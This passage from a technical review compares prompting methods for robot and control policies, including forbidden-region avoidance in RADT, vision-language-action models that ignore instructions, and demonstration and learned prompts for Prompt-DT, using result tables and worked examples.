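| 0.22 | 24.7% | 38.7% | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| 0.24 | 40.9% | 45.7% | 100% | 96.4% |

RADT matched or outperformed the retrained method at every new size, although AM-Lag was better at avoiding boxes of the original size. But RADT's performance deteriorated quickly as the boxes grew, and with the largest boxes the arm spent about 41% of its steps in forbidden regions.

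In the mazes, RADT was trained with three circular forbidden regions and tested with up to seven in the main tests. With seven regions in the simplest maze, RADT and the retrained AM-Lag both spent 12.7% of their steps inside the regions, but RADT reached the goal more often (83% against 78%). WGCSL, which has no explicit mechanism for avoidance, spent 14.5% of its steps inside, so RADT's share was only about an eighth lower. With a single region, RADT's share was about half of WGCSL's (1.5% against 3.1%). In a test with up to 20 regions, RADT still reached the goal more often than AM-Lag, but Li and Zitnik claim that its avoidance was comparable only up to ten regions.

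Li and Zitnik call the tests on new sizes and numbers of regions *zero-shot*, meaning that the model had no additional training for them. These tests differed from training only in having boxes up to 1.5 times as wide and a larger number of regions. The arm and the mazes were the same, and the regions had already appeared in random positions during training. Training was offline, but Li and Zitnik chose which version of each model to keep by running it in the environment every 500 training steps. They kept the version that avoided the regions best among those that still reached the goal reliably, and selected versions of the competing methods in the same way.

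### Why avoidance is not guaranteed

The formula for goals also explains why RADT can enter a forbidden region. When the user sets z to 1, the model favours actions after which the recorded agents more often stayed outside. Those agents moved at random, so they often made a good move and still entered the region later. The prompt therefore changes the odds of each action without ruling any out. Once the agent is inside a forbidden region, setting z = 1 also becomes contradictory, because no training example combines z = 1 with such a state.

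Li and Zitnik treat reaching the goal and avoiding forbidden regions as separate objectives. They give neither priority and do not aim to guarantee avoidance, because some regions are only undesirable, such as a road with construction work, and others are impossible to avoid.

In line with this aim, they measure avoidance as the share of steps spent inside a region. An agent that spends three of its 10 steps inside scores 30%, while one that takes a longer route and spends three of 30 steps inside scores 10%. This stops a policy from looking careful merely because it rushes straight through. But the measure does not show how many episodes had no violations, which would matter more for a region that the agent must never enter. An average of 5% could mean that every episode briefly touches a region or that one in twenty takes place entirely inside one.

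Li and Zitnik tested the policy on a simulated cell with 15 genes involved in mouse heart development, each switched on or off. Each action flips one gene, and other genes then respond in random order. Li and Zitnik ran the policy 200 times without a forbidden state, then forbade the intermediate state it had visited most often and ran it another 200 times. They did this from different starting states, and every run reached the goal.

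From one starting state, the policy always took a longer route around the forbidden state. From another, random transitions still sometimes led there, though less often. In the third case, the policy started in the forbidden state and left after three steps instead of five.

### When the scene gives away the task

RADT needs its prompt to predict the next action, because the same position appears in its training data with many different goals. Training data for vision-language-action models often lack this variety. These models take the goal as a written instruction, such as "pick up the cup on the left", but the camera image in the training data may already show which object to pick up.

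Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, express the problem with Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o)

Here o is the camera image, l is the instruction and a is the action. P(a | o) describes what robots usually do in such a scene, and P(l | a, o) measures how well an action fits the instruction. If a scene only appears with one instruction, P(l | a, o) is 1 for every recorded action, so the model can predict the action equally well from the image alone.

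A few exceptions in the data may not be enough to teach a policy to use the instruction. In one experiment, a robot faced three identical cups. The data contained 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. A policy that always reaches for the middle cup matches 20 of the 22 demonstrations (91%), so reading the instruction can improve its predictions only slightly.

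The form of the data adds to the imbalance. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that a demonstration contains many different image-action pairs but usually only one instruction. Fang and colleagues add that the model typically receives a few dozen language tokens alongside hundreds or thousands of visual ones.

Fang and colleagues tested how much models depended on language by removing the instructions from LIBERO, a common set of simulated tasks for robot arms. The models included π₀ and π₀.₅ from Physical Intelligence, which also developed π∗0.6. The table shows success rates on all four groups of tasks and on LIBERO-Goal alone.

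| Model | All tasks, with instruction | All tasks, without | LIBERO-Goal, with instruction | LIBERO-Goal, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9% | 51.7% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

In LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task, and all three models nearly always failed without it. In other LIBERO tasks, the scene was often enough to identify the task. On tasks that differ in the object to be moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.4% with instructions and 98.2% without. A high score on the standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

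### Familiar scenes with new instructions

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives models new instructions in familiar scenes. Its 50 tasks involve objects that were previously in the background, alternative objects, longer sequences of actions and objects absent from the final stage of training. All are feasible, and each model attempted each one 50 times. The benchmark records whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it completed the training task instead.

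| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Some of these failures could reflect a lack of skill, since the models had little or no practice at the new tasks. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the training task from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. The average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and π₀.₅ rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of the tasks they had failed, although most attempts still failed without the distracting object.

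A real robot made similar mistakes in longer tasks. π₀.₅, trained to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, often kept that order when the instruction reversed it. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, the model often added the banana.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a correction called *counterfactual action guidance*. At each planning step, the program predicts one set of movements with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

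a = a(no instruction) + ω × [a(instruction) − a(no instruction)]

This applies the same idea as classifier-free guidance to the finished movements instead of to each step of generating them, so it also works with models such as OpenVLA-OFT that predict movements directly.

Suppose the familiar object is 10 cm to the left of the gripper and the requested one is 10 cm to the right. The model moves 10 cm left without an instruction and 6 cm left with one, so the instruction shifts the movement only 4 cm to the right. Guidance multiplies this shift by ω. With ω = 3 the robot moves −10 + 3 × 4 = 2 cm to the right, and with ω = 5 it reaches the requested object. With ω = 6 it overshoots by 4 cm, which illustrates why too much guidance makes movements inaccurate. If the instruction didn't change the movement, no value of ω would help.

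The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model with the text removed, or from a separate model trained only on images and actions. The table shows the results for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-CF with ω = 1.5.

| Source of the prediction without an instruction | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
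| Same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

With a separate model, guidance reduced completions of the wrong, habitual task by about 25 percentage points but increased completions of the requested task by only 8.5 points. OpenVLA-OFT, which depended most on the image, completed only 2.1% of the requested tasks with ω = 3.

The usual way to prepare a model for guidance is to omit the condition at random during training, as Amin and colleagues did with their advantage label. But when Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ this way, with some instructions missing, its success on the group of tasks with background objects fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, even with guidance. They believe the omissions caused this drop by weakening the model's already limited use of language.

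On a real robot arm, guidance raised success by 17.2 percentage points on average, but choosing among three cups remained difficult. When asked for the left cup, π₀.₅ picked up the middle one in eight of ten attempts without guidance and reached for it in seven with guidance.

More varied demonstrations also helped. Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ with 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and zero, one or two of each alternative task. The table totals the results for four alternative instructions, with 10 attempts at each.

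| Demonstrations per alternative | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped much more than guidance alone. With no demonstrations, guidance improved results on only one of the four instructions, and the other three failed every time. Fang and colleagues accept that guidance cannot create a missing skill. Guidance also increases the time needed for each plan from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

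### Changing the model instead

Xu and colleagues try to prevent the shortcut during training. In most current models, the action expert, which generates the movements, starts with random weights. They argue that it learns to rely on the image because the data are unbalanced, and that its training signals then damage the language model connected to it. An existing method, *knowledge insulation*, blocks those signals. Their method, APT (action expert pretraining), instead gives the action expert better starting weights.

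1. The action expert learns to predict movements from images alone, while the vision-language model stays frozen. There is no instruction to ignore at this point, and every image has its own action.
2. The program adds new layers to the action expert and supplies the instructions. The whole action expert then trains on the full data, and the vision-language model can train with it.

APT improves language use by first training without language, even though randomly omitting language did serious harm in π₀.₅. An important difference may be that APT supplies the instruction throughout its second stage, so the finished model does not have to work both with and without it.

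Xu and colleagues tested APT on LIBERO-PRO, which either swaps the positions of objects in a familiar scene and keeps the instruction, or asks for a different object in the same scene. The table shows success rates averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Method | Objects in new positions | Different object requested |
|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅, with knowledge insulation | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
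| APT, vision-language model also trained | 27% | 28% |

LangForce trains the model to make its actions more informative about the instruction. This helped with new requests, but the model performed worse than π₀.₅ when the objects moved. APT did better on both tests, though its results with new requests ranged from 62% on tasks about spatial relations to 12% on long tasks.

These methods also differ in architecture and training data. A pick-and-place test isolates the effect of the two stages better because it compares the same design with and without them. The two stages raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%, and with unseen containers from 66% to 92%.

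Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, combine further training of π₀.₅ with corrections that remain active while the robot acts. Like Fang and colleagues, they compare the model's behaviour with and without the instruction. One correction weakens patterns in the model's internal signals that vary more when the instruction is missing. The other works on the velocities that generate the movement. It splits the velocity with the instruction, v, into a part parallel to the velocity without it and a part at right angles, v⊥, and amplifies only the latter:

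v_new = v + γ v⊥

Suppose the velocity is (10, 0) without the instruction and (6, 4) with it. Then v⊥ is (0, 4), and γ = 2 gives (6, 12). Ordinary guidance with a weight of 3 would give (−2, 12). Zhang and colleagues argue that their version keeps movements more realistic. They also describe it as removing visual bias, but the formula leaves the habitual component of 6 unchanged. If the instruction called for movement in exactly the opposite direction, v⊥ would be zero and the correction would do nothing. An exact reversal is unlikely with real movements, which involve many numbers, but it shows that the correction depends on the direction of the change.

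CofactVLA scored 98.5% on LIBERO, compared with 97.5% when Zhang and colleagues replaced their projection with counterfactual action guidance. The difference is small, and models can often succeed on LIBERO without using language. On a real robot in altered conditions, CofactVLA succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 23.5% for π₀.₅. The alterations were mostly visual, such as extra objects or a checked tablecloth, and the only change to an instruction was a paraphrase. These results are good evidence that CofactVLA handles unfamiliar scenes better than π₀.₅, but weaker evidence that it follows new requests in familiar scenes, which APT's tests measure more directly.

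### What rewording can and cannot do

If a robot picks up the wrong cup, rephrasing the instruction can help if the original was ambiguous or used unfamiliar terms. But if the policy has learned to choose its action from the image alone, the probability P(a | o, l) of action a given image o is the same for every instruction l, so neither a person nor a search algorithm can find a wording that changes the action. The policy must first learn from data in which different instructions lead to different actions in the same scene.

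Most of the models tested here fall between these extremes, because their instructions had some effect. Wording closer to the training data might strengthen that effect, but none of these studies tested whether rewording a failed request would make it succeed. The experiment with additional demonstrations suggests that the potential benefit of rewording varies between instructions. Where guidance alone raised success from three to eight attempts out of 10, the model had evidently learned something about the request that better wording might also have brought out. Three instructions failed every time with or without guidance, and there was no sign that the model had learned anything about them that better wording could bring out.

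Success with reworded instructions does not prove that a policy understands them, since paraphrasing does not affect a policy that ignores language. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a version of OpenVLA-OFT scored highest when the wording of instructions changed, with 81.0% against 71.8% for CofactVLA. Yet OpenVLA-OFT also completed 69.1% of the standard LIBERO tasks with no instruction. A better test is to give the policy an instruction for a different task in the same scene.

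## Demonstrations and learned vectors as prompts

If a robot does not respond to an instruction, a user can show it the task instead. A *trajectory prompt* is a short piece of recorded behaviour from the new task. The program places it before the agent's own history, and the transformer must infer the task from it. Because the prompt is a list of numbers, an algorithm can also adjust it while the model's weights stay frozen. Several papers compare the adjusted prompt with the original demonstration, a fairly direct test of whether learned prompts work better than supplied ones in control.

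### How Prompt-DT works

*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced Prompt-DT, an agent for families of tasks in which the tasks within each family differ in one respect. In the Ant-dir family, for example, a simulated four-legged robot must run in a particular direction. The robot's state describes its joints and posture but not the required direction. A few timesteps of an expert's demonstration supply this missing information, because the expert's actions and rewards fit one direction much better than the others.

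The prompt has the same format as the rest of the sequence. If it contains P steps, the model receives

R̂*₁, s*₁, a*₁, …, R̂*_P, s*_P, a*_P, followed by the agent's last 20 steps

where the asterisks mark recorded returns-to-go, states and actions. A five-step prompt brings the total to 3 × (5 + 20) = 75 tokens.

Training teaches the model to use the prompt:

1. For each training task, the program draws a stretch of 20 steps from the records and, separately, a short segment from that task's demonstrations.
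2. It places the segment in front of the stretch.
3. The model predicts every action in the combined sequence, including those in the prompt, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error.

The demonstration segment usually comes from a different episode, so the model can't simply continue it. The segment helps mainly by showing which task the records belong to. It is far too short to copy for a whole episode, so the skill of running must come from the training tasks.

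To test the agent on a new task, the program draws a random segment from a few demonstrations of that task and places it before the usual Decision Transformer input. It then runs the usual loop without changing any weights. A person still sets a target return, such as 500 for Ant-dir, so the agent has a value prompt as well as a trajectory prompt.

| Task family | What varies | Training tasks | Test tasks | Steps in prompt |
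|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | Running forwards or backwards | 2 | The same 2 | 5 |
| Cheetah-vel | Target speed | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-dir | Running direction | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Dial | Which number a robot arm must reach | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Reach | Position a robot hand must reach | 15 | 5 | 2 |

Cheetah-dir tests only whether the agent can recognise a task it was trained on. In Cheetah-vel, the agent loses points for missing the target speed, so returns are negative or, at best, 0.

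### What the demonstration contributes

Xu and colleagues tested one version of the agent with return tokens but no demonstration, and another with a demonstration but no return tokens in its history. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking*, repeated the comparison on four of the families. The table gives their average returns over three training runs and the spread between runs.

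| Task family | Demonstration and return tokens | Demonstration only | Return tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | 934.6 ± 4.4 | 933.2 ± 0.8 | −46.2 ± 3.4 |
| Cheetah-vel | −43.5 ± 3.4 | −43.8 ± 5.2 | −146.6 ± 2.1 |
| Ant-dir | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 426.8 ± 8.0 | 110.5 ± 2.2 |
| Reach | 469.8 ± 29.9 | 447.3 ± 15.0 | 264.1 ± 9.6 |

Removing the demonstration hurt performance far more than removing the return tokens. A request for 500 points does not specify which direction the ant must move to earn them. In principle, the agent could find out by moving and watching how quickly the remaining request falls, but these agents mostly failed to do so. Xu and colleagues found an exception on Dial, where the agent did about as badly with only a demonstration as with only return tokens, and needed both. Hu and colleagues did not repeat Dial.

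The demonstration can be very short. Xu and colleagues varied its length in three families, again with three runs each.

| Steps in prompt | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 926.5 ± 2.9 | −45.3 ± 2.9 | 409.8 ± 9.7 |
| 5 | 927.2 ± 18.0 | −37.9 ± 4.6 | 367.1 ± 10.5 |
| 10 | 925.0 ± 1.4 | −38.4 ± 2.1 | 382.9 ± 25.2 |
| 40 | 926.9 ± 9.3 | −34.4 ± 2.3 | 323.8 ± 9.3 |

A two-step prompt is enough to tell forwards from backwards. Identifying a precise speed seems to take a slightly longer prompt, though the gain from 5 steps to 40 is small. On Ant-dir, the longest prompt did worst. It combined segments from two episodes, and Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the supposedly expert episodes were poor, with negative returns. If so, a longer prompt is more likely to include a bad example.

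The quality of the demonstration matters more than its length. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization*, found that replacing expert prompts with prompts of random quality reduced the return from −43.5 to −127.7 on Cheetah-vel and from 420.2 to 278.7 on Ant-dir. The change made little difference on Reach and none on Cheetah-dir, where the agent only has to tell two familiar tasks apart.

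The damage may occur because a clumsy demonstration fails to reveal the target speed, or because the agent recognises the speed but imitates the clumsiness. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation, since their agent's performance tended to match the quality of its prompt. If they are right, a demonstration is also a value prompt and can override the target return, which stayed at its best possible value of 0 throughout. Their test used only two training runs and did not separate the two explanations. An agent trained on random behaviour did not improve when it received an expert prompt.

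### How far a demonstration can reach

Prompt-DT handled tasks slightly outside its training range reasonably well. Xu and colleagues trained it to run a simulated ant in eight directions and tested it on three outside that range. It did better than agents given no demonstration, although its results varied widely. But it failed on Meta-World ML10, a benchmark of ten different manipulation skills, such as closing a drawer and pressing a button. Running in a new direction only requires adjusting a practised skill, while ML10 in its standard form tests skills that were absent from training. A demonstration of a few steps can identify such a skill without enabling the agent to perform it.

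Demonstrations work as prompts with almost no data, but fine-tuning can outperform them when more data are available. A transformer fine-tuned on only as many steps as the prompt contained did worse than Prompt-DT in every family. With batches of 1,280 samples and 100 updates, it reached 930 on Cheetah-dir, −32 on Cheetah-vel and 470 on Ant-dir, compared with 927.2, −34.4 and 409.8 for the best prompt of any length.

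### Numbers instead of demonstrations

If a demonstration mainly identifies the task, a direct description might work just as well. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning*, tested this by replacing the demonstration with *task parameters* (the target speed, the running direction or the coordinates of the target), which are a goal prompt in this report's terms. They also object that giving an agent a demonstration of a test task is like showing a student the solutions during an exam, and that a robot's user will often have no demonstration to give.

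They also added a second kind of prompt, a set of learned vectors with no assigned meaning. The table shows results on unseen tasks, averaged over three runs, where 0 is a random policy's return and 100 is an expert's.

| Task family | Demonstration | Parameters | Parameters and learned vectors | Learned vectors only | No added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82.5 ± 6.7 | 92.6 ± 2.0 | 92.5 ± 3.0 | 52.4 ± 1.2 | 51.6 ± 0.2 |
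| Reach | 96.2 ± 2.4 | 98.3 ± 1.0 | 98.6 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 4.5 | 63.4 ± 10.9 |
| Push | 132.9 ± 50.6 | 142.4 ± 4.9 | 159.9 ± 18.2 | 88.5 ± 25.9 | 113.4 ± 22.0 |
| Ant-dir | 89.0 ± 4.4 | 90.0 ± 4.4 | 110.4 ± 9.1 | 36.0 ± 2.3 | 37.6 ± 1.4 |
| Cheetah-vel | 91.6 ± 1.8 | 92.3 ± 3.8 | 88.4 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 2.2 | 48.7 ± 1.0 |

Parameters matched or beat demonstrations in every task family, but their lead was clear only in picking and placing. This supports the view that Prompt-DT uses a demonstration largely to recover a few facts about the task. Song and colleagues chose families in which one to three numbers could describe those facts, and the designers knew the numbers. A demonstration remains useful when nobody knows the relevant numbers, or when the model did not receive them in training.

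The learned vectors did not help on their own because they are the same for every task and so contain no information about which one the agent faces. Adding them to the parameters helped considerably on Ant-dir, possibly on Push, and not in the other three families. Their best length also varied. On Ant-dir, 3, 15 and 30 vectors scored 98.3, 110.4 and 100.0, and the main comparison used 15. Choosing the length by its results on the test tasks inflates the method's scores.

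The learned vectors appeared more valuable when the agent had ten skills to learn. Song and colleagues trained one agent on all the ML10 skills and tested it on new object and target positions. Demonstrations scored 63.1, parameters 57.9, and parameters with learned vectors 74.6. This result is consistent with Prompt-DT's failure on the same benchmark, because here the agent had trained on every skill and only the positions were new.

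Song and colleagues trained these vectors together with the transformer's weights, so the vectors work more like extra weights stored at the input than like prompts learned for a frozen model. The team didn't try adding them to a demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped there too.

### Adjusting a demonstration by ranking

Prompt-Tuning DT, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the weights frozen. It starts from a trained Prompt-DT and an ordinary demonstration, then searches for changes to the demonstration that improve the agent's performance. On Cheetah-vel, each step has 1 number for the return-to-go, 20 for the state and 6 for the action, so a five-step prompt is a list of 135 numbers. Prompt-Tuning DT improves this list, x, as follows.

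1. It draws 15 random vectors, ξ₁ to ξ₁₅, and forms 15 slightly different prompts, x + μξᵢ, where μ sets the size of the changes.
2. It runs the frozen model with each prompt and gives each one a score, f, where lower is better.
3. It ranks the prompts and estimates from the ranking which direction makes the score worse.
4. It moves the prompt a short distance in the opposite direction and starts again.

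The estimate is an average over all pairs of prompts:

g = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ (ξ_worse − ξ_better)

Suppose the prompt is a single number, x = 2, and the program tries three changes, −1, 0.5 and 1. It multiplies each change by μ = 0.1 and adds the result to x, which gives the candidates 1.9, 2.05 and 2.1. Ranked from best to worst, the changes are 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Better change | Worse change | Worse − better |
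|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

The differences add up to −4, so the estimate is g = −4/3 ≈ −1.33. Performance gets worse as the prompt's value falls, so the program raises it. With a step size of η = 0.1, the new prompt is x − ηg = 2 + 0.133 = 2.133.

The estimate depends only on the order of the candidate prompts, not on the size of the gaps between their scores, and the method never needs to calculate gradients through the transformer. In principle, a person could rank the prompts by watching the robot and judging which behaviour looks better. Hu and colleagues present the method partly as a way to match human preferences, but their experiments used no human rankings and treated a preference as a wish for more reward.

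The score was computed either offline or online. The *offline* score measured how well the model, given the candidate prompt, predicted the actions in recorded trajectories from the target task. The *online* score was the negative of the total reward the agent earned in a simulator. Using a demonstration unchanged as the prompt requires neither score.

A long prompt is much harder to adjust than one number. Fifteen candidates yield 105 pairs, but the differences between 15 vectors cover at most 14 independent directions, and the prompt has 135 dimensions. Each update is therefore a rough guess, and a limited number of updates will tend to leave the prompt near its starting point. After tuning, the numbers labelled as a state may not describe a position the robot could take. Hu and colleagues plotted the prompts before and after tuning and could see which numbers had changed, but they acknowledged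 that the plot was not directly interpretable.

### Generating a prompt from noise

A search that stays near its initial prompt depends heavily on that prompt. In 2024, Hu and colleagues tried to remove this dependence with Prompt Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates a new five-step prompt from random noise instead of adjusting an existing one. The model generates the prompt's states, actions and rewards, conditioned on the returns-to-go and time steps from a recorded trajectory of the target task.

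Two losses train the generator. The first measures how well it predicts noise added to a real prompt, which teaches it to produce prompts like those in the data. On its own, this loss would yield prompts no better than the data. The second measures how well the frozen Prompt-DT predicts recorded actions when a generated prompt is placed before the recorded history. Backpropagating this error through all the denoising steps teaches the generator to produce prompts that help Prompt-DT predict actions, even if they are unlike those in the data.

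The two losses can conflict. Suppose reducing the first requires a change of (1, 0) in the generator's weights and reducing the second requires (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2), which makes no progress on the first loss. In such cases, Hu and colleagues remove the part of the second change that opposes the first, leaving (0, 2), and add the remainder to the first change to get (1, 2). The generator keeps learning what real prompts look like while it learns which ones help. In their tests, simple addition did worse than this projection in every family.

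The generator has about 170,000 trainable parameters, compared with roughly 240 for a tuned prompt, so it can retain information from the training tasks and be useful even without data from the target task. On ant directions outside the training range, Prompt-DT scored 52.7 with no prompt and 329.2 with a generated one. It scored 526.0 with an expert demonstration and 546.8 with a generated prompt when the generator also had data from the target task. The 52.7 is a weak baseline because Prompt-DT was never trained without a prompt.

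Generated prompts are not always good. When Hu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator, its prompts did worse than expert demonstrations in three of the four families.

### Reading the demonstration better

Other researchers kept the demonstration as it was and changed how the model uses it. Prompt-DT draws one short segment at random and keeps it for the entire episode, although a segment from the start of a movement may help little later. *Hierarchical Prompt Decision Transformer* (Wang, Wang and Qi, 2024) splits the prompt's function in two.

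- A *global token* identifies the task. A small network turns each transition in the demonstration (a return, state and action with the state and return that follow) into a vector, and the program averages the vectors into one.
- *Adaptive tokens* give advice for the current moment. At every step, the program finds the three points in the demonstration whose return-to-go and state are closest to the agent's own, averages their tokens and adds the result to the agent's current tokens.

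The global token matters most when tasks are very different. Without it, the return on Cheetah-dir fell from 959.4 to 680.8, because the agent often ran the wrong way. The adaptive tokens matter most when tasks are similar, and removing them lowered the return on Cheetah-vel from −26.7 to −47.8.

The complete method beat Prompt-DT in all seven families that Wang and colleagues tested, with three runs each. The largest improvements were from −37.9 to −26.7 on Cheetah-vel and from 497.5 to 569.5 on picking and placing. Wang and colleagues also changed how the model represents time, which accounts for some of the gain. The method needs no tuning on the new task, but the repeated lookups slow it down. Five ant episodes took 13.8 seconds instead of 8.1, although Wang and colleagues attribute part of the increase to longer episodes.

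Yang and Xu (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Fewshot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, address a different weakness, which is that these agents learn to read prompts from little data. They start from DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million weights, and replace the layers that handle words with layers that handle states, actions and returns. They then train it with *low-rank adaptation*, which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a correction, W = W₀ + AB, where A and B are two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

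Yang and Xu also add a loss that makes prompts from different tasks easier to tell apart. In one version, the model learns to identify the task from the prompt alone. In the other, which works without task names, training pulls together the representations of related prompts and pushes the rest apart. They add this loss because tuning a prompt at test time does not always work and can do harm when tasks are too similar. Like Wang and colleagues, they train the model to use supplied prompts better rather than search for a new prompt.

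### Do learned prompts win?

The 2024 paper on Prompt Diffuser compares supplied prompts, learned prompts and fine-tuning on the same four families. Each figure is an average over three runs. The "soft prompt" method, borrowed from language models, adjusts the prompt by following the gradient of the loss.

| Method | Cheetah-dir | Cheetah-vel | Ant-dir | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration, unchanged | 934.6 ± 4.4 | −43.5 ± 3.4 | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 469.8 ± 29.9 |
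| Soft prompt | 940.2 ± 1.0 | −41.8 ± 2.1 | 379.1 ± 33.7 | 448.7 ± 41.3 |
| Prompt-Tuning DT | 941.5 ± 3.2 | −39.5 ± 3.7 | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 472.5 ± 29.0 |
| Prompt Diffuser | 945.3 ± 7.2 | −35.3 ± 2.4 | 432.1 ± 6.7 | 555.7 ± 6.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 936.9 ± 4.8 | −40.1 ± 3.8 | 425.2 ± 8.6 | 478.1 ± 27.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, all data | 950.6 ± 1.2 | −23.0 ± 1.1 | 494.2 ± 2.3 | 564.7 ± 0.7 |

Whether learning the prompt helps depends on the method. The soft prompt did worse than the unchanged demonstration on Ant-dir and Reach. Prompt-Tuning DT did better than the demonstration in all four task families, but only by about 9% on Cheetah-vel and less than 2% on the others, and the two methods' ranges overlap in every family. Prompt Diffuser beat the demonstration by a large margin on Reach and by smaller margins on the other three.

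The gains from Prompt-Tuning DT are small but probably not just noise. Hu and colleagues also tried prompts of 2, 5 and 10 steps in each family, and the tuned prompt was ahead in all 12 cases. On Ant-dir, tuning a five-step demonstration adds 7.7 to the score. Differences between papers are much larger. With the demonstration unchanged, Prompt-DT scores 367.1 in the original paper, 375.6 in the paper by Wang and colleagues and 420.2 in the paper by Hu and colleagues.

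Comparing scores across papers can reverse which prompt scores higher. Wang and colleagues list the unchanged demonstration at −37.9 on Cheetah-vel and the tuned prompt at −39.5, which puts the demonstration ahead. The first figure matches the one in the original Prompt-DT paper and the second matches the one in the 2023 tuning paper, so the two probably come from separate experiments. The tuned prompt is slightly ahead in their other six families.

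The supplied prompt was also a weak baseline. The program picked a random segment of an expert demonstration, and nobody checked whether it worked as a prompt. Prompt-Tuning DT scores 15 candidates at every update. A fair comparison would draw 15 demonstrations, score them on the same data and keep the best, but neither tuning paper reports such a test. The results show that an algorithm can improve on an arbitrary expert demonstration, but not that it can beat one a person selected with care.

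Learned prompts also had more information. A demonstration used without tuning takes five steps from the new task, whereas prompt tuning needs further recorded trajectories or a simulator. The exact amount is unclear because the two papers describe the data differently. According to the 2023 paper, prompt tuning and fine-tuning in this comparison used the full replay buffer, the complete record of an agent's training. The 2024 paper repeats the same scores and spread but describes the data as a few expert demonstrations.

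Prompt tuning can match fine-tuning the whole model, but this depends on the amount of data and training. The two perform equally well in the table's ordinary comparison, and the 2023 paper found that prompt tuning was better with 32 to 256 samples. Fine-tuning can damage a model when data are scarce, and in one test on Cheetah-vel the return fell below −120 before it recovered. But with all the data and five times as many passes through them, fine-tuning did much better than every learned prompt on Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir (last row of the table). A prompt of a few hundred numbers takes little storage and is hard to damage in training, but it can't capture as much from a large dataset as the model's weights can.

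A prompt cannot add much skill. In 2023, Hu and colleagues gave expert demonstrations as prompts to agents trained on mediocre walking, running and hopping. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the agents averaged 61.6 with no demonstration, 62.0 with one and 63.1 with one tuned on a small set of expert data. Full fine-tuning on the same data reached only 63.2.

The starting prompt often mattered more than the tuning. Hu and colleagues started Prompt-Tuning DT from expert, medium and random demonstrations on Cheetah-vel and tuned each on 256 samples of varying quality. They ran each combination three times.

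| Data used for tuning | Expert start | Medium start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −42.1 ± 1.3 | −42.7 ± 6.3 | −49.9 ± 1.6 |
| Medium | −41.4 ± 0.8 | −42.9 ± 5.6 | −50.3 ± 1.9 |
| Random | −41.2 ± 0.8 | −42.1 ± 6.3 | −50.4 ± 1.9 |

A random start lowered the score by about 8 or 9 points, roughly twice the gain from tuning an expert demonstration in the main comparison. The quality of the tuning data made almost no difference, which suggests that the data gave the search little more than a general correction. Results depend more on the start in the 2024 paper, which gives about −50 for a medium start and −90 for a random one. It does not explain why these figures differ from the earlier ones.

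In both accounts, tuning helps most when the original prompt is bad. Random prompts scored −127.7 without tuning, so even a tuned score of −90 is a large improvement, while an expert prompt gained only a few points. Prompt Diffuser scored between −32.5 and −34.4 whichever prompt it started from, which is the best evidence that a learned prompt can work without a good demonstration. However, several of those nine results have identical scores and spreads, and all nine come from a single task family.

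## Hand-written and optimised prompts for language-model agents

The control experiments compared learned prompts with numbers that researchers picked or demonstrations that a program drew at random. Language-model agents allow a more interesting comparison because people write most of their prompts and an optimiser can rewrite them. These agents are also transformer policies. Their state is the text so far, including any tool results, and their action is the next piece of text, which may be a command to search a database or run a program.

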